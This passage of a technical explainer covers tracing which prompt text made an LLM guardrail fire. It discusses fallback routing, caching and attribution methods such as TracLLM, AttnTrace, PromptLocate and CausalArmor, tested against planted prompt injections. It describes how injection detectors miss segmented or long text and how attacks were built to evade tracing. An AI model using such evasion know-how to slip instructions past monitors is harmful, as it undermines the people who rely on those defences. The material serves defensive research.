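Developers can easily overlook which model receives the request. After a fallback, Claude Code stays on the fallback model, so a retry in the same session tests that model's guardrails. Starting each run in a new session on the original model avoids this. Users can also choose to be asked before a switch. With that setting, a flagged request in a scripted run ends in a refusal, which a script can count.

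Anthropic's API can cause a similar problem. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered a conversation, and may send later requests with the same opening directly to that model. An edited request could then appear to fall back even though the original model's classifier never fired on it. Replaying the request without the fallback setting avoids this.

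The same request can also get different results by chance. If a guardrail checks the model's answer, the wording it checks may change from run to run. Suppose a guardrail fires on a flagged request in four out of five runs. The nine-run search above works only if the guardrail fires in six of those runs, and if the runs are independent, it will fire in all six only about 26% of the time. Running each version three times and counting any firing as a positive raises that to about 95%, as long as harmless versions never trigger the guardrail, which the control runs can check.

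The account may also affect whether a guardrail fires. Anthropic says its work on reducing false positives includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but its help page doesn't list them. So if a colleague runs the same request successfully, that is only weak evidence that the text isn't the trigger. Famulare reports that the fallbacks happened on "my account", which also raises this possibility. Testing the same set-up from another account would have helped to check it.

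Finally, the provider may change the classifier during the investigation. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change when the model doesn't, so using the same model name doesn't guarantee the same classifier. A developer who runs their own guardrail can keep using the version recorded in the log. Anyone else should finish the search quickly and replay the original request and the control throughout. If the original request stops triggering the guardrail partway through, later passes may be the result of an update, and the developer has to start again.

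### What tests on many prompts show

Testing many prompts can show what kinds of text a guardrail tends to flag. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, each in a new chat without a system prompt. Fable 5 fell back on 243 of them, or 48.6%, before it wrote anything. It began to answer another 21 before a safety interruption stopped it, and it fully answered the remaining 236.

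The researchers also counted how often questions with particular words fell back.

| Word | Questions containing it | Fell back |
|---|---|---|
| "cancer" | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| "survive" | 22 | 21 (95%) |
| "cured" | 54 | 47 (87%) |
| "spread" | 10 | 10 (100%) |

The four words aren't a reliable list of triggers. Fable 5 fully answered "Does a lump mean cancer?", so the word "cancer" wasn't enough by itself, although Claburn quotes an immunologist, Derya Unutmaz, who wrote on X that Fable 5 flagged it as a biosecurity risk. The words weren't necessary either, since "How do I get my skin pigment back?" contains none of them and fell back.

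The words also occur together and in particular kinds of question. "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" includes the name of a disease, is about the chances of recovery and contains two words from the table. Any of these features, or a combination, could have raised the score. Only one of the 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment fell back, but Adiniaev and colleagues point out that such questions rarely include the name of a disease, so their data can't separate the effect of the question type from that of the vocabulary.

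One pair of questions comes close to an experiment because only one word differs. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" fell back, while the same question about high blood pressure got a full answer. The researchers ran each question only once, so the difference could be chance. If the first question fell back in all twenty of twenty runs and the second in none, the change of word would clearly matter in that sentence. That still wouldn't show that "low" triggers the classifier in other sentences.

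To test "cured", a researcher could change only that word in a disease question, then use it in a question unrelated to disease, such as how long a ham should be cured. Adiniaev and colleagues didn't rewrite and resubmit any question, and they say that a controlled rephrasing test is still needed. In their June preprint, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (2026), they concluded that fallback tracked disease vocabulary and framing "rather than unsafe intent". They were more cautious in the version published in October, which says that the design cannot identify which feature triggered the classifier.

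One guardrail can be a poor guide to what triggers another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the same questions, but only 25 of those were among the 243 that triggered a fallback on Fable 5. A developer who used Gemini as a substitute for Fable 5 would have missed the other 218.

The 48.6% isn't a general false alarm rate either, because nobody independently judged whether each question was harmless, and Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's own figure of under 5% counts sessions on every subject, so it can be correct even if half of all health questions fell back.

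The unsigned test run through Claude Code compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a control. Both models got the same instructions and the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. Fable 5's guardrail blocked 43 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so a fault in the test software probably didn't cause the blocks. The guardrail blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry, 8 of 15 on college medicine and none of 15 on computer security. A four-question gap is too small to be confident that the classifier was stricter on high-school biology than on virology.

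### The August 2026 update

These results apply to a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced. According to Adiniaev and colleagues, the company suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier after experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. In its own tests, the retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, but still expected them on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

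We can't use the 85% to work out how many of the 243 health questions would pass now, because Anthropic measured a different set of requests. Someone would have to run the 500 questions again, and that run would test the new classifier.

The update also reached services at different times. Anthropic gives 6 August as the date for its own apps and developer platform, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. For a while, two developers on different services could have sent the same text to the same model and had different classifiers score it.

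Famulare's diagnosis is now hard to test for the same reason. The classifier that fired in June is no longer running, so if he reconnected the disease-burden server today, typed "hello!" and got an ordinary answer from Fable 5, his diagnosis could still be right.

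## How can the responsible passage be found in a very long prompt?

Replaying edited copies of a request works when the request has 11 or even 64 segments. An agent that has spent hours reading documents may send hundreds of passages in one request, which slows the search and can change how the guardrail behaves.

### Input limits and chunks

Many guardrails accept much less text than the model they protect. In 2025, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small open classifier for detecting attempts to take control of a model, read at most 512 tokens at a time. Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepted 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and another 10,000 for all documents combined. Vendors revise these limits, so an investigator needs the limit for the guardrail version recorded in the log.

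If software cuts the text off at the limit, the search is shorter because nothing after the cut can have triggered the guardrail. But if the guardrail doesn't fire, the developer still doesn't know whether the rest of the prompt would trigger it. Splitting the prompt into chunks and scoring each one is more careful. The login-bug request has 16,065 tokens, so it would need 32 chunks of 512. When the guardrail fires on one chunk, the developer has narrowed the trigger to about 400 words without replaying anything.

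Chunking, like the single-segment test, can miss a trigger that depends on two passages together. If the penetration-test report is in chunk 3 and the login code is in chunk 20, each chunk passes on its own, although the guardrail would fire on the pair. Overlapping the chunks helps when a boundary splits a sentence, but not when the two passages are pages apart.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a detector can miss when it checks text in segments. It tested DataSentinel, which looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has hidden in text the model will read. DataSentinel rarely misjudged complete samples, but when given one segment at a time, it missed 81% of the contaminated ones. Another test spread one injected prompt over three of a product's ten reviews. Given each review separately, DataSentinel missed 69% of the contaminated reviews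 and flagged 60% of the clean ones.

Chunking also multiplies false alarms. If each of n independent chunks has a chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.1% of clean chunks, it would wrongly flag about 3% of clean 32-chunk prompts and 18% of clean 200-chunk prompts, assuming the chunks are independent. They aren't truly independent, so the real rates are probably lower. To keep the rate for a whole 200-chunk prompt at 0.1%, a developer would need a threshold that only one clean chunk in 200,000 reaches, which would let more harmful text through.

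Scoring the whole prompt at once can fail too. AttnTrace (Wang et al.) tested DataSentinel on prompts built from documents averaging about 11,000 words, and DataSentinel flagged all of them, including the clean ones. The released version of DataSentinel had no long examples in its training data.

### ContextCite and TracLLM

Most methods designed for long prompts explain a model's answer, not a guardrail's decision. They start from the recorded answer and look for the passages that made the model likely to write it.

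Cohen-Wang and colleagues published an early one, ContextCite, in 2024. It removes random selections of passages, records the probability of the answer each time, and fits a linear equation to the results:

p ≈ b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if it wasn't, and wᵢ is the passage's estimated contribution. The fitting procedure pushes most of the weights to zero, which suits a long prompt with a few responsible passages. But the equation adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent passages that have an effect only in combination. If we fit a plain version of it to the decisions in the earlier redundant and joint cases, A and B each get a weight of 1/2 in both cases. ContextCite therefore has much the same limitation as the Shapley value, which doesn't distinguish redundant passages from joint ones.

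TracLLM, which Wang and colleagues designed for long prompts, reduces the work by scoring groups of passages before single ones. The investigator chooses K, the number of passages to return. The search then runs as follows:

1. Halve the list of passages repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group by how much it contributes to the probability of the recorded answer.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
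4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

For a prompt with 200 passages and K = 5, the rounds look like this.

| Round | Groups scored | Passages in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 or 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 or 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | Up to 10 | 1 |

The search scores at most 58 groups. If it estimates Shapley values from 20 random orders, it takes roughly 1,160 model runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly. Later runs are also shorter because they leave out the discarded text.

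Averaging over random orders can hide a passage that matters only in combination with others. In the joint case, the report's Shapley value is half of its largest contribution. To avoid this, TracLLM averages only the top 20% of a group's contributions. In a test with five planted documents, this raised precision and recall by up to 12 percentage points.

TracLLM also runs the search with three scoring methods: the single-segment test, leave-one-out and the Shapley value. It gives each passage the highest of its three scores, so a passage that one method misses can still reach the final list.

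Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage in both the joint case, where the model gives the answer only if all the passages in some set are present, and the redundant case, where any one of them is enough. A group that contains none of the responsible passages never changes the answer, so its Shapley value is zero, while a group that contains at least one has a value above zero. If K is at least the number of responsible passages, the search never has to discard a group that contains one.

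The proof assumes exact Shapley values, which the software only estimates. It also doesn't cover mixed cases, such as when one passage is enough alone and two others work only as a pair.

### AttnTrace

AttnTrace, a later method from the same research group, avoids most of those runs by using the model's attention weights. A language model builds its representation of each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions. The weights for each token add up to 1. Each layer computes many sets of weights in parallel, in units called heads.

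AttnTrace runs the model on the prompt followed by the recorded answer. For each prompt token, it averages the attention weights from the answer's tokens across all heads and layers. Wang and colleagues found two problems with then averaging these numbers over each passage.

A few tokens in a passage, often full stops, receive most of the attention. Averaging over all the tokens hides the difference between passages, so AttnTrace averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

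Several passages that push the model towards the same answer also have to share a fixed total of attention. To deal with this, AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the passages, measures attention in that smaller prompt, and repeats this 30 times. Whenever one copy of an instruction is drawn, there is about a 60% chance that a given second copy is absent, which leaves more attention for the first. The score for passage t is then:

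α(t) = (e₁(t) + e₂(t) + … + e₃₀(t)) / 30

Each e is the average weight of the passage's five strongest tokens in one draw, or 0 if the draw left the passage out.

### Results on planted instructions

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on questions about long documents. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, then divided the text into 100-word passages. Each method had to return five passages. In the table, precision is the share of returned passages that were contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated passages the method returned. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on A100 graphics processors.

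| Method | MuSiQue (11,214 words on average): precision, recall, seconds | NarrativeQA (18,409 words): precision, recall, seconds | QMSum (10,614 words): precision, recall, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 0.13, 192 | 0.21, 0.18, 464 | 0.19, 0.15, 182 |
| Single-segment test | 0.94, 0.77, 4 | 0.95, 0.83, 5 | 0.98, 0.77, 4 |
| ContextCite | 0.72, 0.60, 411 | 0.78, 0.69, 648 | 0.90, 0.70, 362 |
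| TracLLM | 0.94, 0.77, 404 | 0.96, 0.84, 645 | 0.98, 0.77, 359 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99, 0.81, 22 | 0.96, 0.85, 44 | 0.99, 0.78, 19 |

Recall looks low partly because an instruction that crosses the boundary between two passages contaminates both. The MuSiQue figures imply about 6.1 contaminated passages per document, so a method that returns five passages can't have recall much above 0.82.

Leave-one-out does so badly here because the prompt contains five copies of the same instruction, and removing one leaves four in place. The single-segment test is a sensible first try, since it nearly matches TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, but it does poorly when passages work together. When Wang and colleagues planted pairs of passages that misled the model only in combination, the single-segment test found 14% of them and TracLLM found 95%. In a later run of that experiment, TracLLM and AttnTrace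 both found 98%, but TracLLM took about 389 seconds and AttnTrace about 21.

TracLLM returns a fixed number of passages, which can be too few or too many. With ten planted instructions, five passages can't be enough, so the researchers removed the passages that TracLLM had found and ran it again until the answer changed. This took 2.11 runs on average and reached a recall of 0.80. With a single planted instruction, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 but its precision was 0.24, because most of the five passages it had to return were not responsible.

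The results hold across models. With three planted instructions, TracLLM's recall on MuSiQue ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 over six models. AttnTrace's ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 over twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Attention weights aren't available for closed models, so AttnTrace used those from Llama 3.1 8B instead.

It is less clear that these results hold for longer prompts. The longest set of documents averaged about 18,400 words, and current models accept prompts many times that length. A timing test went up to 40,000 words, where computing Shapley values directly took 18 times as long as TracLLM, but the test used a single example and did not measure accuracy.

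An attacker who expects planted text to be traced may try to hide it. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM against 13 existing attacks, but none were designed to evade it, and they rely on their proof for attacks that are. They designed two attacks against AttnTrace. In one, they optimised a planted text to attract little attention while still producing the wrong answer. AttnTrace ranked that text first every time the attack succeeded.

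The other attack split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the document. AttnTrace's recall was 0.77 to 0.87 when it returned five passages and 0.88 to 0.98 when it returned ten, though more than half of those ten were clean. The researchers had to remove the user's own instruction for this test because current models resisted the attack.

### Does attention explain anything?

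Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite two 2019 papers from this debate, *Is attention interpretable?* and *Attention is not not explanation*.

The objection is that an attention weight measures how much of a token's information the model mixed in at one point, not how much that information changed the answer. Later layers may ignore it. Full stops, for example, attract a lot of attention, but nobody would say that a full stop caused an answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that models use full stops to collect information about the surrounding sentence. If this hypothesis is right, a high weight on a full stop is a clue that the sentence mattered.

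The best answer to doubts about attention weights comes from deleting the passages they rank highest and checking whether the attack still works. In a MuSiQue test with three planted instructions, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. After researchers removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it succeeded 1% of the time. Whatever attention weights mean, they usually led to passages that affected whether the attack succeeded.

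That success rate is an average over many attacks and applies to five passages at once, so it doesn't show that the top-ranked passage mattered in a particular incident. An investigator can check by deleting the passage and running the model once more. Using attention to choose which passages to test takes little compute, but the evidence comes from the deletion.

### Locating the text after a detector fires

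Jia and colleagues' PromptLocate starts from text that a detector has already flagged, so it is the closest of these methods to tracing a guardrail's decision. It uses a version of DataSentinel retrained to judge segments as well as complete samples.

PromptLocate cuts the text into segments wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next. It then uses binary search to find the shortest opening portion that makes the detector fire, which takes about six detector runs for 64 segments. It marks the last segment of that portion as contaminated, removes it, and repeats the search until the remaining text passes.

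Each test starts at the beginning of the prompt, so the detector has more context than it gets from an isolated chunk. The search also behaves differently from delta debugging. If segments 10 and 50 are copies, it finds 10, removes it, and then finds 50. If they trigger the detector only together, the shortest portion that triggers it ends at 50. Once 50 is removed, the remaining text passes, so the search stops without identifying 10. The result is therefore the segment that completed the trigger, and earlier segments may have contributed.

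An injected prompt often includes data for its instruction to work on, and detectors tend to miss that part. PromptLocate looks for it with GPT-2, a small language model. It calculates:

log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text and suspect text)

If the result is positive, the suspect text makes what follows less likely, which suggests that the suspect text doesn't belong there. PromptLocate marks it as injected if the detector also finds no injection in the remaining text.

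Jia and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Agent's setting | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 65% | 0% |
| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 | 54% | 6% |
| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 | 92% | 5% |
| Workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 23% | 6% |

In the review test where one-at-a-time screening had failed, the full method missed 2% of the contaminated reviews and flagged 1% of the clean ones. Jia and colleagues also designed eight attacks to evade the method. The average scores for how closely the located text matched the true injected text were between 0.86 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

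Much of the improvement comes from the search itself and doesn't require a retrained detector, which is useful because a developer usually can't retrain a provider's guardrail. With the ordinary version of DataSentinel, testing segments one at a time scored 0.55 on the same scale, and testing opening portions scored 0.92. Testing opening portions didn't help a less accurate detector, which scored 0.66 that way and 0.68 on single segments.

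PromptLocate works poorly on long text. A search took about 11 seconds on average on a modest graphics processor, but the two examples that Jia and colleagues time in detail have only 76 and 356 words. When Wang and colleagues tried PromptLocate on the MuSiQue documents, 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked were clean. Jinyuan Jia is an author of both papers, so this result doesn't come only from a rival team. Wang and colleagues suspect the problem is the detector, which wasn't trained on long text.

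Tracing first and detecting afterwards worked better than running the detector on the whole prompt. AttnTrace picked the three passages that contributed most to the model's answer, and DataSentinel checked only those. DataSentinel's false alarm rate on clean MuSiQue prompts fell from 100% to 6%, but it now missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. The method needs the model's answer, so it can't stop a request before the model has responded.

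*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents' skill files. A small model reads the whole file, and the method ranks the file's headings, paragraphs and list items by the attention they receive. A second model then judges only the highest-ranked ones. Passing on fewer of them saves compute and gives the second model less irrelevant text to read, but it raises the risk of leaving out the malicious one.

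A detector can also be built to report the passage's location. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes one that classifies each token as part of an injected instruction or not, then combines those results to classify the whole text. With a detector like this, the record of the firing already includes the suspect words. A deletion test is still worthwhile because the detector may flag the wrong words.

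### Attribution while the agent runs

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use attribution as the guardrail itself. CausalArmor waits until an agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or writing a file. It then measures how much the user's request and each tool result contributed to that action:

Δ(X) = log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except X)

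This is leave-one-out applied to the action's log probability. CausalArmor divides each result by the number of tokens in the action so that one threshold works for short and long actions.

By default, CausalArmor fires if any tool result contributed more to the agent's proposed action than the user's request did. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to summarise some web pages and the agent proposes to email a password file. If the request contributed 0.1 and one page contributed 2.3, CausalArmor fires on that page. A second model rewrites the page to remove the instruction to email the file, and a placeholder replaces the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the page. The agent then decides again what to do.

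The frontier model behind the agent may not report probabilities, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them. It processes the original context and every shortened version in one batch, which comes to fourteen versions when there are twelve tool results. Kim and colleagues found that substitute models above 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks.

CausalArmor was tested on 115 shopping tasks from DoomArena, with an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. In these tasks, an attacking model follows the conversation and changes the product catalogue in response.

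| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Running time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| PiGuard, a trained classifier | 55.1% | 5.6% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 3.7% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor is useful for tracing because it has already identified a tool result by the time it fires. If the software logs that result and the contributions, nobody has to search for the trigger afterwards. The log wouldn't show which sentence in the result was responsible, because the method treats each tool result as one segment.

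Leave-one-out can also miss the responsible text when it is redundant, such as when two pages contain the same instruction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over many segments. They argue that this is hard in ordinary language and report that CausalArmor withstood attacks over several turns in AgentDojo. They suggest testing groups of segments in future work.

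### From a model's answer to a classifier's score

The table shows what each method explains and how much of the evidence comes from guardrails.

| Method | What it explains | Evidence from guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | A model's answer | None in the tests above |
| TracLLM | A model's answer | None |
| AttnTrace | A model's answer | Its selected passages reduced two detectors' false alarms, but it didn't explain their decisions |
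| PromptLocate | Which text in a flagged sample is injected | Direct, for prompt-injection detectors on short text |
| CausalArmor | An agent's proposed action | It is a guardrail, and explains its own firing |

None of these tests involved a cybersecurity or biology classifier, the kind that raised the false alarms on Fable 5. To apply the methods to such a classifier, a developer has to change what the methods measure.

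TracLLM and ContextCite can be adapted to a classifier by replacing the probability of the recorded answer with the classifier's score f(S). TracLLM can even use a guardrail that returns only a yes or no, because its proof is already about an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Its guarantee for purely joint and purely redundant triggers therefore also holds for classifiers, under the same assumptions. It is unknown whether the two methods are as accurate with classifiers, which may give odd scores to a prompt with most of its passages missing, as we saw with deletion tests.

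The number of runs is a practical obstacle. A company can run its own small classifier 1,160 times without much trouble, but sending a provider 1,160 variations of a flagged request would be slow and expensive, and it would look like the probing that providers try to discourage.

AttnTrace needs a bigger change because it measures attention from a written answer, and an input classifier doesn't write one. If the classifier is a language model, an investigator could use the attention from the position where it produces its verdict. For a probe, the main model's attention shows which text fed into the activations, but the probe uses only some of the information in them, so much of that attention may be unrelated to the score. Either way, the investigator needs access to the model's internals, which usually only the provider has.

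A substitute model is less promising for tracing a guardrail's decision than for tracing an answer. Llama could stand in for GPT-5 because AttnTrace gave it the recorded answer, and both models had to connect that answer to the same text. A substitute classifier would need to allow and forbid the same text as the original. The health questions given to both Gemini and Fable 5 suggest how much two guardrails can differ.

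PromptLocate's search over opening portions of the prompt is therefore the most practical choice for someone who can see only whether a guardrail fired. It takes about eight runs for 200 segments. The search assumes that once an opening portion triggers the guardrail, every longer one does too, so the developer should confirm the result by deleting the segment from the full request and checking whether the guardrail still fires.

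An agent's log may already narrow the search. Each request usually extends the previous one, so the guardrail has already scored shorter versions of the flagged prompt. If a request with 180 passages passed and the next one, with 200, was flagged, the passage that completed the trigger is probably among the last 20, and finding it takes about five runs. If that passage triggers the guardrail only in combination with an earlier one, the earlier one could be anywhere in the first 180. One way to look for it would be a TracLLM-style search using the classifier's score.

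## What does caching hide from the trace?

Each request in an agent's run repeats most of the previous one because the model keeps no state between requests, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation. Providers store some of the computation in a prompt cache to avoid reprocessing the same text. Prompt caching does little harm to a trace, but other kinds of stored data can break the link between a guardrail's decision and the text that caused it.

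### How a prompt cache works

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token, and it uses them whenever later tokens refer back to that one. A prompt cache stores these numbers, and OpenAI specifies that its cache doesn't store the tokens themselves. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how a request uses the cache:

1. The developer marks a breakpoint, the position up to which the provider should store the computation, or lets the provider choose one.
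2. The provider computes a hash of everything up to the breakpoint, starting with the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages.
3. If a recent request stored an entry under the same hash, the provider loads it. Otherwise it looks for a shorter match, checking up to 20 positions in all.
4. The model processes only the text after the match, or the whole prompt if there is no match. The provider stores a new entry once the answer begins.

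Anthropic keeps a cache entry for five minutes by default, and OpenAI keeps one for at least 30 minutes on its recent models. Each use renews the entry. The match must be exact, so changing one character in a tool description prevents the provider from reusing anything cached after it.

The client still sends the cached text as part of the request, so a cache hit removes no evidence if the developer logged the full request.

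A saved list of messages omits part of the request. For example, turning on web search in Anthropic's API changes the system prompt. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* can serve as a checklist of what to save. It describes a discount for retrying a refused request on another model, which applies only if the retry matches the original in every field that shapes the prompt. Those fields include the system prompt, messages, tool definitions, tool choice and thinking settings. The headers that turn on experimental features generally have to match too. Even a log with all of these can be incomplete, because OpenAI puts a hidden system message before everything the developer sends.

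Caching can also make a request look much smaller than it was. Anthropic's `input_tokens` field counts only the tokens after the last cache breakpoint, so a request with a cached 200,000-token document and a 50-token question shows up as 50 input tokens. Someone reading only that field might think the guardrail had almost nothing to score. The total is that count plus the tokens read from and written to the cache. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives the same formula for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud model service. OpenAI's input count already includes cached tokens, so adding them again would count them twice.

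These counts can help with a trace. Suppose a 100,000-token request passes a guardrail, and two minutes later the guardrail fires on a 102,000-token request. If the provider read 100,000 tokens from the cache, the first 100,000 tokens were identical to text it had processed recently, and only the last 2,000 can be new. A cache miss is weaker evidence that the opening changed, because the entry may have expired or the request may have reached an OpenAI machine that didn't have it.

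### Do guardrails score cached text again?

Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all publish guides to prompt caching, but none appears to state whether guardrails score cached text again. Anthropic says its checks review everything the model reads, and makes no exception for cached text. AWS says Bedrock evaluates the input against a guardrail's policies during the call to the model, and doesn't mention caching there either.

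According to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, a refused request to Claude Fable 5 qualifies for a billing credit only if it had read from the cache. This implies that requests with cached text can still trigger a classifier, but it doesn't show whether the classifier scored the cached part again or only the new text.

The answer may depend on the kind of guardrail. Prompt caches are specific to a model, so a separate classifier can't reuse the main model's keys and values and has to process the text itself or keep its own cache. A probe uses the main model's activations, which the model doesn't recompute for cached tokens. The provider could store the probe's earlier results, or apply the probe only to new tokens, whose activations contain some information about the earlier text. These are inferences from how the systems work, and the providers don't describe which option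 they use.

If a guardrail scored only new text, it might miss a trigger that combines an old passage with a new one. A replay without the cache could also produce a different decision from the original run. To check whether caching affects the decision, a developer can replay the unchanged request several times with caching and several times without it. Anthropic's API caches only when the developer requests it. On OpenAI's recent models, the developer can prevent caching by choosing the explicit caching option and setting no breakpoints.

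### Conversations that the provider stores

Some interfaces let a developer send only the newest message and an identifier for the earlier conversation. The provider then adds that conversation to the request. In 2025, OpenAI's Responses API did this with the `previous_response_id` field. This loses evidence in a way that a prompt cache doesn't, because the client no longer sends the earlier text.

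Suppose a programmer gives an agent the penetration-test report in turn 1, discusses it in turn 2, and types "Now run the tests" in turn 3. A guardrail fires on turn 3 because of the report and the new instruction together. The client's record of that turn contains only the instruction and an identifier, not the report.

If the client logged every turn, the developer can follow the identifiers back and rebuild the conversation. The log must include the messages, the model's answers, and the results of any tools the provider ran, such as a web search. Those results may never have passed through the client. If another program added a turn to the same conversation, the developer needs that program's log too.

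Joining the pieces in order may still not reproduce what the model read. With `previous_response_id`, the top-level instructions from an earlier response didn't carry over to the next one, so a developer who included them would be testing the wrong text. Deletion tests also require rebuilding the request, because a developer can't leave out one paragraph when sending only an identifier. Keeping the conversation in the application and sending it in full avoids these problems but makes requests larger.

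### Stored answers and stored verdicts

With a prompt cache, the model still writes a new answer each time. An answer cache skips the model and returns an answer the model wrote earlier. Some answer caches require an identical prompt, while others accept a similar one. The latter convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare the lists, and return the stored answer if the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

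Suppose a programmer asks a model how to test whether an account locks after repeated wrong passwords, and the request includes a penetration-test report. The model writes a script based on the report, and the script is cached. The next day, a colleague asks almost the same question without the report and receives the cached script, which an output guardrail blocks. The model never received the colleague's request, so nothing in that request led it to write the script.

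Deleting segments from the colleague's request would therefore not reveal the cause, and could mislead the investigator. Each altered request might miss the cache and get a fresh, harmless answer, which would make every deleted segment look responsible. The log needs to record that the answer came from a cache, along with the trace and span that produced it. OpenTelemetry can record this connection with a span link, which can point to a span in another trace. If the original request came from a different customer, privacy rules may prevent the investigator from reading it.

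A company can also store guardrail verdicts to avoid scoring the same file or command twice, but a stored verdict may stay in use after the policy changes. Suppose a guardrail blocks a password-lockout test on 20 September and stores "block" under the command's hash. On 1 October, the company decides to allow such tests. If the agent proposes the same command the next day, the software may still return "block".

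If a cached block was decided under the September policy, the log might list the October policy next to it, and the same input would pass if replayed through the current guardrail. An outdated "pass" is harder to notice, because people rarely investigate a guardrail that didn't fire. To prevent both problems, developers can compute the cache hash from the text, guardrail version, policy version and threshold, so that a change to any of them forces a new check. The record should also contain the time and span of the original decision.

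The three caching guides don't describe a cache of guardrail verdicts. The closest documented example is Anthropic's sticky routing, which stores a choice of model.

### Sticky routing after a fallback

When automatic fallback is on, sticky routing can send a conversation's later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids an attempt that the classifier would probably stop again. Anthropic stores the model's name with a hash of the conversation's opening, but doesn't store the messages.

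The invented log below shows three turns sent to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

| Turn | New text in the request | Marker in the answer | Attempts in `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A question about a login function, with its source file | None | Fable 5 wrote 310 tokens |
| 2 | A follow-up question, with search results that include the penetration-test report | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, category "cyber" | Fable 5 wrote 0 tokens, then Opus 4.8 wrote 280 |
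| 3 | A request to rename a variable | None | Opus 4.8 wrote 150 tokens |

Viewed by itself, turn 3 shows a harmless request answered by Opus 4.8, with no marker to explain why that model answered. A developer could easily assume that a classifier had flagged the variable name.

The usage record rules this out. Its only entry for turn 3 is a `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 never ran on that request. The developer should then look for the most recent marker in the conversation, which is in turn 2 and gives the category as cybersecurity. Turn 1 had passed, so the developer should test the search results first. Anthropic tells developers to send the marker back with the conversation history, so a saved copy of turn 3's request should contain it too.

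Two of the three answers came from the fallback model, but the classifier fired only once. Counting `fallback_message` entries would give two firings here instead of one, and the error grows with every turn that follows a fallback.

Copied conversations may be harder to trace. If a developer copies the conversation after turn 2 and continues it as a separate task, the copy might go straight to Opus 4.8 because it shares its opening with the original, and the firing that caused this would be recorded in the other task's log. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the conversation the hash covers, so a developer would have to test this.

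Sticky routing can also outlast a change to the classifier. If Anthropic replaced a classifier at noon, a conversation that fell back at 11:50 could stay on Opus 4.8 until about 12:50, even if the new classifier would have let it through. Anthropic also warns that it may retry the original model at any time, so a conversation can switch between models without any change by the developer.

In June 2026, Anthropic applied sticky routing only to non-streamed requests. A streamed request could create the record but not use it. The current version covers both kinds of request, so sticky routing might explain an unmarked turn in a streamed log from November but not in one from June.

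Developers who handle fallbacks in their own application can see the same pattern for a different reason. Anthropic's software library records which model accepted a request and sends later requests directly to that model. The application holds this record, so the one-hour limit on Anthropic's servers doesn't apply to it. If a developer mistakenly shared the record between conversations, a guardrail firing in one could change which model responds in another.

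### What a replay costs

The agent's own requests mostly add text at the end, so the provider can reuse the cached text before it. Deletion tests often change text near the beginning, so the provider has to reprocess everything after the change. The table gives the input cost of a 100,000-token request at Anthropic's prices in November 2026.

| Model | Without caching | Writing all of it to the cache | Reading all of it from the cache |
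|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.02 |
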